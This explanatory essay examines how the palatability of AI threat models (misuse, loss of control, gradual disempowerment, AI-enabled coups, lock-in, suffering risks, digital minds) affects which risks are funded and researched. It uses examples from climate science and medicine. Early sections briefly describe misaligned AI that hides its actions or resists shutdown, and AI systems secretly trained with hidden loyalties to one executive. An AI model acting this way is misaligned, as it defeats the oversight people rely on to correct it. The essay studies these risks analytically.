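# How the palatability of threat models shapes which AI risks get researched

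## Threat models, and what makes one easy to accept

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fear that terrorists will use it to make a pathogen. Others fear that AI systems will slip out of human control, and a smaller number worry mostly about suffering in the far future, perhaps in minds that run on computers. Each of these is a *threat model*, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and with what result. Funders, scientists and officials have to choose among threat models because money and researchers are scarce, and some threat models are much easier to bring up in a meeting than others. The *palatability* of a threat model is how readily an audience will hear it, repeat it and lend their name to it, whatever its likelihood. The question is how far palatability, rather than the size or likelihood of the danger, has decided which AI risks researchers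 study.

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, still defines threat modelling in roughly the original sense, as a process for finding an AI system's weak points and anticipating how it could cause harm. AI safety researchers have extended the term to cover whole accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and which account they choose affects their daily work. The *Threat Model Literature Review*, by a team at the AI company DeepMind, assessed published accounts of how AI with the wrong goals could end in catastrophe, in order to generate research projects and choose among them.

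### The scenarios

The simplest threat model is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, typically to carry out a cyberattack or to make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. The evidence for weapons is more indirect. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make one.

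In a loss of control scenario, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual cause is misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Such a system might hide its actions or resist shutdown, and the worst scenarios end in human extinction. An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

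*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route without a rebellion. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. Once AI does the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has little incentive to give its citizens a say. The firms that profit can spend money to shape policy and opinion in favour of more automation. Humans may end up unable to influence the systems they depend on, even though no single step looks like a takeover.

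In the power concentration threat model, the villain is again human: a person or small group uses AI to gain control that others cannot check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one version. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person. A chief executive could secretly train that loyalty into a company's AI systems, which would pass it on to the systems they help build, eventually including military ones.

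Value lock-in occurs when one set of values or one power structure becomes fixed for a very long time. A coup could cause it, since AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely, but a well-meaning majority could also lock in its own mistakes. Lock-in doesn't require anyone to die, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts a permanent dystopian society as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

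A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by origin. Powerful actors may cause the suffering as a side effect of a large project or inflict it on purpose, or it may arise naturally without them. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk that is frightening because it creates terrible experiences, whereas most existential risks are frightening because they prevent good ones.

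Digital minds are AI systems or other computer-based minds that might have experiences or interests of their own. In this threat model the AI is the victim, because people might copy, retrain and delete such minds in enormous numbers without ever finding out whether it hurts them. At a large enough scale, this becomes a suffering risk too.

These categories overlap. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk about artificial general intelligence, Ngo (2024) noted that his fellow speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are but all accepted misuse and misalignment. He then proposed dropping even that distinction. The secret-loyalty coup shows why someone might want to, since it is misuse by the chief executive but looks just like misalignment to everyone else in the company. Anyone who counts grants by threat model has to decide where to put a project that audits models for hidden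 loyalties, and the totals will depend on that decision.

### Palatability and the things it resembles

Bengio and colleagues use the standard definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of a harm. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, also considers how neglected a problem is and how tractable, meaning how much progress an extra unit of work is likely to bring. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai (2025) connects neglect by researchers and funders with a problem's legibility, which is how easily decision-makers can understand the problem and see whether anyone has solved it. None of these criteria measures how a threat model sounds to the person hearing it.

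The coup scenario is extremely severe because the winner might rule one or more countries indefinitely. Its likelihood is much harder to judge, because it depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote, and on whether armies and governments choose to deploy it. Forethought believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts immediately. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, thinks so few people have tried anything that it is hard to tell how tractable the problem is. The scenario is only partly legible. Anyone who has heard of a coup can understand it, but secret loyalties are hard to detect, so a minister could not easily check that a company had dealt with them.

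How palatable a threat model is depends on the audience. The people Forethought considers most likely to plot to seize power are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who are also best placed to adopt the countermeasures. A voter may find this threat model plausible, even satisfying, while a chief executive may hear it as an accusation. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to want these protections, since none of them can be sure of being the one who ends up in charge.

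Palatability, tractability and neglectedness are distinct, but in practice they affect each other. Low palatability can lower tractability. If a scenario embarrasses regulators and the solution needs their cooperation, progress will be slow, and a donor who passes it over for that reason is not necessarily making a mistake. But low palatability can also make a subject more neglected. If researchers avoid a subject because it sounds odd, an extra researcher there should accomplish more than in a crowded field, so a donor who takes neglectedness seriously ought to move money towards it. Donors who do so should offset some of the bias against unpalatable subjects, at least in theory.

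### What makes a scenario easy to accept

People seem to accept a scenario more easily when it resembles harms they already know, has an identifiable culprit, needs no unusual moral premise, implies nothing shameful about them, and does not sound like fiction. This working list is based more on complaints from people in the field than on experiments.

Misuse does well on nearly every count. Hackers and nerve gas are familiar threats, and someone is clearly to blame. Gradual disempowerment does badly, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that people find it hard to see how much institutions' dependence on human labour protects them, because nobody has ever lived without that protection. There is also no culprit, since the harm comes from firms and governments responding to competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar case, the "AI race", in which competitive pressure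 drives everyone to deploy AI unsafely although this is in no one's interest.

A skilled communicator can sometimes supply the missing culprit. Holly Elmore, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, recommended describing the situation as a small number of companies exposing the whole world to a risk from which they alone would greatly profit. This description gives the audience someone to be angry with, though the technical danger is the same. Choosing which features of a problem to stress, and so what kind of problem it appears to be, is called *framing*.

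Moral premises make suffering risks (s-risks) harder to accept. Almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the main research group on the subject, also holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. A person can worry about s-risks without believing this, but the belief makes it much easier to prioritize them. Concern about lock-in often draws on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of the present. To take harm to digital minds seriously, a listener must accept that a computer program could be a victim. Researchers who write for governments can avoid that question. Bengio and colleagues, for example, state that they define capabilities such as deception without assuming anything about whether AI systems are conscious.

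Digital minds also raise the awkward possibility that the listener is the wrongdoer. A company that runs millions of copies of a model has an obvious motive to hope that the model isn't conscious, and so does a customer who uses one all day.

Resemblance to science fiction can also make a threat model harder for reviewers to accept, though it may hold a newspaper reader's attention. Hadshar admits that the military coup scenarios "may sound far-fetched" and calls another route, in which a group with vastly superior AI outwits a country, "even more sci-fi". Two interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* objected to jargon and science-fiction language among AI safety people, and four thought that some voices push views that are too extreme or weird. But David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, told the same interviewer that the field was too scared of phrases like "AI might take over", which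 get attention and make the concern clear. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* likewise recommends vivid stories, preferably ones that feature a person.

### Different audiences accept different scenarios

Researchers tend to like problems they can run experiments on. Nine of the 17 interviewees complained that the field relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. Two thought it right to concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will grow out of current language models, however likely that is, because researchers can study those models now. Their reason is tractability, which is different from palatability. All 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so their views are weak evidence of what machine learning researchers in general think. Legg, Goodman and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind narrow their focus in a similar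 way. They name misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as the main areas of danger, then focus on technical approaches to the first two.

Security officials already have departments for hacking and for weapons, so a scenario that fits one of them needs little explanation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists the capabilities for which international "red line" initiatives seek safeguards: unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. The list includes loss of control only as separate behaviours that a laboratory can test for, and it omits lock-in and suffering.

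Public opinion is harder to interpret. In an appeal for more media outreach, Noah Wilson quotes a finding by the research group Rethink Priorities that US adults see a non-negligible risk of AI causing extinction within 50 years but still generally expect AI to do more good than harm. Wilson concludes that the public supports AI safety but does not treat it as a priority, which suggests that people can accept a scenario without acting on it.

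Some donors will fund subjects that no government ministry is clearly responsible for. CLR's institutional funders include Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the views of two people have unusual influence.

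### Who pays, and under what names

Governments and AI companies fund this research too. Bengio and colleagues mention seed grants of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in total, from the UK AI Security Institute for projects that protect societal systems. Companies employ their own safety researchers and also give money away. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience.

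Several organisations have changed their names, which makes older documents confusing.

| Earlier name | Present name | Year of change | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Philanthropic funder |
| Foundational Research Institute | Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | 2020 | Research on suffering risks; part of the Effective Altruism Foundation until the end of 2021 |
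| Singularity Institute | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2013 | Early AI safety research group |
| UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | Government testing and research |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2025 | Government testing and standards |

Both government bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in the same year. Budgets and job advertisements are better evidence than the new names of whether their work also changed.

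### The causal claim

Palatability may shape research in several steps: advocates stress the more acceptable scenarios in public, funders put money into those scenarios, the money creates jobs, and the people hired study those scenarios and neglect the rest. Any of these steps could fail. Funders may read technical papers and ignore advocates, no one may want the job a grant pays for, and researchers do not always work on what their employer intended.

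A correlation between how much a threat model is emphasized and how much it is researched would be only weak evidence that palatability shapes research. According to Kulveit and colleagues, misuse and abrupt takeover by misaligned AI have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. Palatability would explain that, but so would a sincere belief that these are the most likely catastrophes. Some researchers do seem to find takeover plausible, since seven of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* accepted that story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Research could also drive emphasis, if researchers pick problems on which they can make progress and their results then attract publicity.

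Takeover fits poorly with the idea that palatable threat models get more research. It sounds more like a film plot than almost anything else on the list, yet it became the field's standard worry. Perhaps palatability matters less than suspected, or perhaps takeover only had to be palatable to the few people who were choosing what to research at the time.

The most useful evidence would come from cases where the presentation of a risk changed but estimates of the danger did not, or where a funder openly explained why it had stopped funding work on a risk. Suffering risks and value lock-in are good tests because their proponents consider them among the worst possible outcomes but find them hard to present. If funders support neither and cannot cite low likelihood or poor tractability as the reason, palatability becomes a serious explanation.

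## Theories of how framing selects research problems

Sociologists of science have long asked why researchers take up some problems and leave others alone, and several of their answers have little to do with how serious the problem is. Their theories come from studies of subjects such as cancer biology, Victorian physics and industrial pollution, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. The theories also lead to different predictions about which AI risks will attract research, and some explain neglect without reference to palatability.

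### Worth studying and possible to study

Scientists' theories shape where they expect to find something. Harriet Zuckerman made this point in a 1978 article on theory choice and problem choice. As Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) summarise it in *Undone Science*, scientists can know that they are ignorant of something and still decide, because of their theoretical commitments, that it isn't worth studying. In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1986) examined a possible example, asking whether bacterial sex was discovered later than it should have been. Biologists had long assumed that bacteria reproduce only by dividing, so they had little reason to look, and squeamishness is unlikely to explain any delay.

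An AI researcher who is sure that software cannot have experiences will likewise see nothing to investigate in digital minds. Softer wording won't help, because the researcher ignores the subject out of this belief rather than embarrassment. On this theory, the neglect ends when the belief changes.

A problem also has to be feasible. Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories, argued in 1987 that scientists have to construct "do-able" problems by aligning three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory with its staff and equipment, and the wider world of sponsors, colleagues and regulators. A biologist whose experiment works may still drop it if the laboratory has no room for it or no agency will fund it. Fujimura (1988) argued that so many laboratories joined the same bandwagon because they could adopt a package that combined the oncogene theory of cancer with recombinant DNA techniques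 for testing it.

Misalignment now has something like this package, since researchers have theories of how training could produce bad goals and language models on which to test them. Nobody has a standard experiment for suffering in the far future. Fujimura's account therefore predicts that misalignment will attract more researchers even if everyone finds the two subjects equally respectable. But sponsors also help make a problem do-able. If donors had spent ten years paying for tools to detect value lock-in, it might look much more tractable now. The poor tractability a funder cites may therefore be the result of earlier funders' tastes.

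### Respectability and drama

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science in public when they want authority, money or freedom from interference. He called this boundary-work. His main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and had to compete with the Church and engineers. Tyndall called science empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but when contrasting it with engineering he called it theoretical and compared its value to that of Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith for choosing whichever description helped at the time, because science really is all of these things.

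Anatomists in early 19th-century Edinburgh did boundary-work against phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The anatomists and their allies said that phrenology was too vague to test, that its supporters had religious ambitions, and that they appealed to the public instead of to experts. Edinburgh University denied a professorship to George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists adopted some phrenological ideas but still excluded Combe.

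AI safety researchers who want standing among other computer scientists have similar reasons to call their field experimental and to keep away from people who talk about astronomical suffering. If Gieryn's account applies here, they will describe the field differently to different audiences, and parts of the excluded subject will later return under a more respectable name. Phrenology is a poor example for critics of this exclusion, though, because the anatomists were right to reject its claims about bumps on the skull. Respectable scientists exclude bad ideas as well as unwelcome ones, and boundary-work looks much the same in both cases.

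Gieryn also shows scientists using boundaries to avoid blame. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had to answer officials who feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military. The panel replied that university research had contributed very little, and blamed equipment purchases, espionage and lawbreaking companies. Yet when it argued for better funding, it stressed how much technology depends on that research. AI companies have a comparable interest in threat models in which the culprit is an outsider, such as a terrorist who misuses a model, rather than a chief executive who plots a coup.

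Hilgartner and Bosk's (1988) model suggests why AI takeover might succeed in winning attention, even though boundary-work ought to count against a threat that sounds like a film plot. In the model, public attention is scarce, and each arena of public debate, such as the news media, has a limited "carrying capacity" for problems. People who promote different problems compete for places and need sustained drama to keep them. Success in one arena feeds back into others. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the resulting hierarchy: a few problems achieve celebrity, a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. The model is meant to cover social problems generally, and Hilgartner and Bosk proposed ways to test it.

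Applied to AI, the model predicts more attention for takeover and engineered pandemics than for gradual disempowerment, which has no single dramatic moment. It also implies that a threat model can fail to get attention even if nobody objects to it. An editor who has just run a long article on killer viruses may feel that readers have had enough AI catastrophe for the month. If this competition matters, attention to one AI risk should rise at the expense of the others. If attention to all of them rises together, either the arenas now have more room for AI or the feedback between arenas is stronger than the competition.

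The two theories conflict over AI takeover only if the same people make every decision. A scenario's drama may help get it into a newspaper but count against it with a reviewer who dislikes drama. This would make the case of takeover less puzzling, particularly if the early supporters of research on it did not depend on reviewers.

### Undone science

*Undone science* is research that a social movement or other civil society group considers worthwhile but that institutions ignore or leave unfunded or unfinished. Frickel and colleagues bring together four field and interview studies of such research, three of them about health and the environment.

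In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, wanted governments around the Great Lakes to presume that the whole class of chlorinated chemicals was dangerous. The industry and its regulators insisted on judging one substance at a time. The campaigners argued that nobody could ever finish testing the thousands of substances individually. Research on alternatives to chlorine had little money and few chemists. Once regulators had decided to assess chemicals one at a time, it was unclear who would use research on the whole class. A government that tests individual AI models for specific dangerous capabilities may have just as little use for research on gradual disempowerment, where the harm comes from many systems and institutions together.

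Residents living beside refineries in California and Louisiana collected air over a few minutes in cheap devices called buckets, to catch the peaks of pollution during accidents and flaring. Official standards used averages over hours or longer. Because the residents had their samples analysed by a federally recognised method, experts gave the readings some credence, and Shell began its own monitoring in one Louisiana town. But officials refused to compare the readings with the legal limits, and whether short peaks make people ill stayed largely unexamined. Similarly, a researcher on suffering risks who borrowed a standard test for language models might get others to consider the test result, but not the concerns about the far future.

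A movement's own members can also cause research to go undone. Supporters of a leading British breast cancer charity raised money for genetic research and mostly thought it improper to tell scientists what to study. Only a marginal part of the wider movement pressed for research on environmental causes of the disease. Donors who defer to established AI safety researchers could similarly reproduce those researchers' priorities, including any neglect of suffering risks, even if no one is hostile to research on them.

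In the study most closely related to palatability, 41 researchers at prestigious US universities described work they had avoided because it was taboo or politically sensitive. One would experiment only on animals such as mice and fruit flies, for fear of animal rights activists. Some alcohol researchers avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, since many Americans consider anything short of abstinence unacceptable. The interviewees had learned which work to avoid when activists or others attacked them or a colleague. Frickel and colleagues conclude that a field's agenda can change in this way even when its funding hardly changes. If AI researchers avoid studying digital minds because they once saw a colleague laughed at, counting grants may not reveal this at all. How often researchers avoid work for such reasons is unknown, because the interviewers selected fields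 to show the range of these experiences, not how common they were.

Undone science can also have a commercial cause. According to *Symposium*, a 2021 article on reproductive medicine, when research on a technology's risks is missing, there is often much more industry-funded research supporting its safety and efficacy. AI companies could produce the same pattern by paying for the safety work that helps them sell a product, whatever they think of other safety topics.

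### When solving a visible problem does harm

In all these theories the cost of neglect is the research that doesn't get done. Wei Dai's argument of November 2025, in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, is more alarming, because it implies that work on the popular problems may itself do harm. It runs as follows:

1. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system, or to allow its deployment, while a safety problem that they understand appears unsolved.
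2. They may well go ahead despite a problem that they don't understand or have never noticed.
3. Solving a problem they do understand therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward.
4. Researchers then have less time for the obscure problems. If those could be catastrophic, work on the visible ones has low or even negative expected value.
5. Work on an obscure problem has no such cost, and making it visible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders will then wait for a solution.

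Dai's examples of visible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons and, at Elon Musk's company xAI, models that sound "woke".

Suppose researchers will solve one visible problem in four years, another in eight, and an obscure problem in seven. Leaders wait for both visible problems to be solved and deploy in year eight, when the obscure one has been solved too. If a donor pays for extra work that solves the eight-year problem in six, leaders deploy in year six with the obscure problem still open. If someone had also made leaders understand the obscure problem, they would have waited until year seven. Extra work on the four-year problem would not have changed the deployment date, so the argument applies only to problems that are holding up deployment.

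An obvious objection is that this argument assumes leaders will delay deployment until the problem is solved, and they may not. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If companies will deploy in year six regardless, solving the eight-year problem by then is simply good.

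Dai replied that one can replace "legible" with "likely to gate deployment" and keep the conclusion. This fixes the logic, but the argument then covers fewer problems, and a researcher has to guess which ones. A commenter gave a plausible example of a problem it no longer covers. Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was mediocre, so improving that document would not bring deployment forward and may make the model safer.

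Legibility also comes in degrees, as Dai acknowledges. When leaders only half understand a problem, work on it may help them understand the rest. Researchers can often make faster progress once a problem is visible, because they can demonstrate it in real systems and try out solutions. Dai reconstructs a related argument by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, that some obscure problems can only be solved by people who have first worked on more visible ones. Dai's own argument is best read as a warning about problems that leaders are known to be waiting to see solved. As general advice to avoid popular problems, it assumes that leaders will hold back until those problems are solved, and its critics had seen little such restraint when they replied.

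Illegibility and low palatability are easy to confuse because both lead to neglect. One commenter listed four reasons why a problem might be illegible. It may affect only future systems, take a long chain of reasoning to understand, conflict with a mistaken assumption about present systems, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. Only the last concerns palatability. A better explanation can help people follow a long chain of reasoning, but it will do little to persuade a minister who already understands the coup scenario and doesn't want to be seen discussing it.

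### Small disadvantages at five gates

Suppose a scenario must pass five gates before it affects policy. Someone must mention it in public, a donor must fund work on it, an organisation must find people to hire, reviewers must accept the results, and officials must use them. The pass rate at each gate is the share of scenarios reaching it that get through, so multiplying the five rates gives the share of all scenarios that pass every gate. The rates below are invented.

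| Pass rates | Share that survives all five gates |
|---|---|
| 0.8 at every gate | 33% |
| 0.6 at one gate, 0.8 at the other four | 25% |
| 0.6 at every gate | 8% |
| 0.6 at four gates, 0.9 with donors | 12% |
| 0.6 at the first gate, 1.0 afterwards | 60% |

Scenarios that pass each of the five gates with probability 0.8 are about four times as likely to reach policy as those that pass with probability 0.6, because (0.8/0.6)⁵ is about 4.2. At each gate, though, they are only a third more likely to pass. Someone who watched only the reviewers, or only the donors, would see a mild preference and could easily think it reasonable.

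The factor of four depends on the disadvantage recurring at every gate. If success at one gate makes success at the next more likely, as it does between Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas, a scenario that gets into the newspapers may pass the later gates much more easily, and the gap shrinks. Donors who look for neglected subjects can offset some of the disadvantage, though in the table even a very sympathetic donor only raises the survival rate from 8% to 12%. A donor willing to fund unpublicised work removes the first gate, which raises the rate slightly more, to 13%.

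The disadvantage would compound in the same way whatever made reviewers pass fewer papers on suffering risks. The reason might be that the papers are worse, rather than that the topic is unpalatable.

### Telling palatability from its rivals

The simplest rival explanation is that funders support work on the dangers they think most likely. One could test this by asking them privately for probabilities and comparing the answers with their spending. But people may not think very hard about a scenario they dislike, in which case palatability has already affected the probabilities. A sudden reversal is more informative, because if a foundation drops a subject in a year when nobody has learned anything new about the risk, a changed estimate of the danger probably doesn't explain the decision.

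An experiment could rule out tractability by keeping the work the same and changing only the wording. For example, a project that audits AI models for hidden loyalties could honestly be presented as protection against misaligned AI or against a coup. Experimenters could send each version to a different group of randomly chosen reviewers, with the same methods, staff and budget. If one version got more money, the difficulty of the audit could not be the reason. Reviewers might still think that a coup is less likely, or that companies would refuse to use the results, so the experimenters would need to ask about both.

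Rare diseases come close to a natural version of this test. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* describes how medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected them, until patient associations drew medical, political and public attention to them. The diseases presumably did not become more common when the patients organised. However, the article also lists high costs and low profits among the usual reasons research goes undone, and better wording would not make a drug for a few hundred patients profitable.

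Funders may also sincerely care less about some victims than others. A donor who gives no weight to digital minds, or to people who will live in a million years, has a reason to fund other work even if supporting these causes wouldn't be embarrassing. Such a donor should make the same choice in private as in public. A donor worried about palatability would be more willing to give anonymously or through an intermediary than openly, and might explain a refusal by citing reputation or the burden of defending a grant. Funders rarely explain refusals in public, so the reasons Good Ventures gave for withdrawing from digital minds are useful evidence. A foundation that gives up one odd project to protect its reputation and fifty other projects is responding to palatability, but it may be right to do so.

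Technical change is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from palatability. New AI systems make some dangers more credible and give researchers something to experiment on. If this drives shifts in research, they should follow the release of new systems and appear among funders who answer to very different audiences. If research shifts after an election or a scandal, with no new system to explain it, palatability becomes more plausible. But a single event can change both the technology and what is palatable. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave researchers a new kind of system to study and also made it much easier to talk about AI risk without sounding eccentric, so a rise in funding soon afterwards would be poor evidence for either explanation.

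## Measured cases from climate science, medicine and nanotechnology

Climate scientists publish probabilities for different amounts of warming. Nobody has figures of that quality for AI catastrophes, so climate research is a better place to check whether scientists study the outcomes they consider likely. Medicine and nanotechnology have no such probabilities, but in both fields a subject became politically awkward at a known date, and there is some record of what researchers did next.

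### Likely warming and studied warming

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, compared the likelihood of each level of warming with how often it appeared in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They counted every temperature written as "X °C" in the panel's fifth assessment (2013–14) and its special reports up to 2019. They took the likelihoods from a curve in a 2015 book by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, which gives the chance of each amount of warming at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. They focused on 700 parts per million, a level that many standard scenarios pass before 2100.

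| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | The single most likely value | Under 3% |
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C, and 2 °C also came up far more often than its probability justified. This was partly because governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C at the 2015 Paris climate summit. When Jehn and colleagues excluded that report, 1.5 °C's share of mentions fell but was still higher than its probability justified.

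The count is crude, as they admit. Many mentions of higher temperatures did not refer to global warming. Of one volume's three mentions of 8 °C, for example, one concerned local warming in the Arctic and another the temperature that suits salmon. Errors of this kind make the gap look smaller than it is. The choice of concentration matters more. Without the special report, mentions and probabilities roughly matched at 550 parts per million, which is about the level the world would reach if governments carried out the policies they had announced by 2020. The size of the mismatch therefore depends heavily on how far one trusts governments to do so.

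A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covered every IPCC report up to April 2022 and about 11,000 temperature mentions in them. It found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C. The fifth gave more attention to warming below 2 °C, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above it. The special report on 1.5 °C explains little of this shift, since leaving it out only lowers the share of 1.5 °C mentions from 49% to 45%. Expected warming had not fallen to match, as median estimates under existing policies were still 2.5 to 2.9 °C.

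When Jehn and colleagues posted this paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that nearly the reverse was true. Studies of climate impacts rely heavily on RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions scenario that implies about 4.3 °C of warming. Researchers often write "RCP8.5" instead of the temperature, so a search for temperatures misses these studies. Jehn and colleagues answered that they had counted scenario names too. They said mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, much less than the shift in temperatures, and that they couldn't make a comparison with earlier assessments because the scenarios were new. This answer supports the critic at least as much as the paper, because a slight rise in mentions of the most extreme scenario makes it hard to believe that researchers were abandoning severe warming. Another commenter suspected that the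 IPCC's authors were just naming the Paris targets more often, and suggested checking how many low temperatures appear next to phrases like "policy targets". Jehn liked the idea, which would be the obvious next test.

Critics also thought the 2015 probability curve was too wide, because later work had made very high warming look less likely. The authors replied that they chose the curve because it was well known and its makers had shared their data. They added that a newer curve would narrow the gap but not close it. They seem to be right about moderate warming and wrong about extreme warming. A 2021 forecast put warming by 2100 between 2.1 and 3.9 °C, entirely above 2 °C but far below 6 °C.

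The counts are therefore at most weak evidence about palatability. Jehn and colleagues think the most obvious cause is that researchers supply what policymakers ask for, and a government that has promised to hold warming to 1.5 °C has good reason to ask what that would involve. Something similar could happen with AI if officials adopt a list of dangers and researchers then study the items on it. The calculation can't be repeated for AI, because there is no agreed probability curve for AI takeover or value lock-in to compare with the number of papers. Counts of AI papers would also depend on the search terms. A search for "power concentration" would miss an audit for hidden loyalties that didn't use the phrase, just as a search for temperatures misses papers that mention only RCP8.5.

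### Erring on the side of least drama

Jehn and colleagues also mention a habit of caution among climate scientists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) coined the phrase "erring on the side of least drama" for this habit in *Climate change prediction*. They hypothesize that scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Unlike ordinary caution, this would push errors in one direction.

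Brysse and colleagues began with forecasts that later measurements could check. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than any of the panel's models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Temperature forecasts were more accurate, though the panel's first report predicted too much warming. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues used overlap a good deal, and the researchers concede that each error may have a different explanation. A model that leaves out a poorly understood process will often underestimate change, even if the scientists who built it weren't trying to avoid dramatic predictions.

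Their two case studies come closer to showing motives. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned in a press release that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The authors knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

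The other case concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose disintegration could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers saw parts of the ice moving much faster than the models allowed. The IPCC considered publishing rough estimates from simpler methods, or calling its figure a probable lower bound. It instead assumed that the flow of ice would stay about the same this century, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors told the interviewers that the panel's decision was the best judgment possible at the time, which may well be true.

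These scientists' private beliefs would be better evidence, and a little of that evidence exists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in a 2009 interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two of the panel's assessments, agreed that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Two interviews aren't enough to establish how common this was.

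Large consensus reports on AI may have the same weakness, since dozens of experts can more easily agree on a cautious sentence. But climate scientists mostly faced attack from one side, whereas people who write about AI get attention as well as ridicule for alarming predictions, and some have colleagues who would find a reassuring forecast more suspicious than a frightening one. Researchers can check sea-level forecasts against tide gauges, and they can check past forecasts of AI capabilities, but they can't check forecasts of permanent lock-in.

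### Researchers who changed their words or their subject

The best evidence of what a scare does to individual researchers comes from a political row over sex research in the United States. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October members of Congress questioned the agency's director about ten grants, and a committee staffer then mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, found them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

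Neither the funding nor the diseases changed. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 researchers whose grants had come under attack, then surveyed all 162 researchers in that group. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of grant applications. One respondent said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended such changes.

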